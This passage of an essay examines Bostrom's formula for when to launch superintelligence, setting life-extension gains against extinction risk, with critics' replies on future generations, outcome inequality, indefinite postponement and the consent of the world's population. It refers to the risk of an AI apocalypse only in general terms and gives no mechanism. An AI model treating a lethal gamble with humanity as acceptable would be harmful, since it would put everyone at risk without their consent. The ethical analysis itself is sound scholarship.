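In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk in the formula can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that a launch would kill. The commenter who had tested a 10% sacrifice for future generations objected that the formula would then justify a launch that was certain to kill 97% of people and let the other 3% live for 1,400 years. The average over everyone would be 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, which is more than the 40 they would have without a launch. The commenter added that if future people matter at all, a 97% risk of extinction is even worse than certainly killing 97% of people, because the surviving 3% could still have descendants.

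Bostrom replied that the simple formula shows only when life expectancy rises, not what risk is acceptable, and that his later models include other considerations. The commenter answered that the later models have the same problem at lower levels of risk. For example, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the optimal launch date under the undiscounted timing model comes when the risk is still 32%.

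Bostrom also suggested that killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, and that some people care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. A rule that penalizes unequal outcomes can separate the two cases. One such rule finds the equal lifespan that would be as good as each outcome, then takes the expected value. If everyone lives or dies together, a 97% risk of death still scores 42 years. If 97% of people are certain to die, applying the square root to lifespans gives an equal lifespan of (0.03 × √1,400)² ≈ 1.3 years, so the planner refuses. But this rule doesn't address the point about descendants, and under it the planner still accepts the shared gamble.

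The same commenter asked whether the planner would ever launch, since next year's population could also prefer to wait. In the basic model it would, because the level of risk at which it should launch stays the same from year to year, and safety progress eventually lowers the actual risk to that level. Bostrom recognises that real decision-makers might keep postponing, either because they discount hyperbolically or because each new group in power is young and healthy enough to prefer waiting.

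### Other ways to live longer, and consent

Critics also point out that superintelligence may not be the only way to extend life. Bostrom models a fall in mortality before launch but doesn't estimate how likely it is. If medicine reduced the death rate to 1/1,400 once the system was ready, the 1.3-year pause in his scenario would lengthen to 6.3 years, or to 14.9 years with a discount rate of 1.5% instead of 3%. Replying to a comment about preserving people's bodies at low temperatures for later revival, he agreed that progress in preservation or anti-ageing medicine would justify a slower launch. But few people have chosen preservation, and anti-ageing research has been slow.

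In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom's analysis leaves out future people and most of what living people want. Bostrom does consider people's concern for their relatives, but argues that grandparents' wish for a later launch roughly cancels out their grandchildren's wish for an earlier one. Häggström replies that he cares about generations not yet born, and that the average person would be appalled at risking an AI apocalypse for the chance to live to 1,000. He also criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent, and thinks a launch should at least have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

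In reply to similar comments, Bostrom said that he doesn't hold that only existing people matter, but that this view might deserve some seats in a moral parliament. He argued that governments come closer to serving existing citizens than to serving all possible future people equally. He also said that calculating the trade-offs doesn't settle who should decide, and compared it to a patient studying the odds of an operation before choosing whether to have it. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but a patient can refuse surgery whatever other patients choose, while a launch would expose everyone to the risk, including those who had refused.
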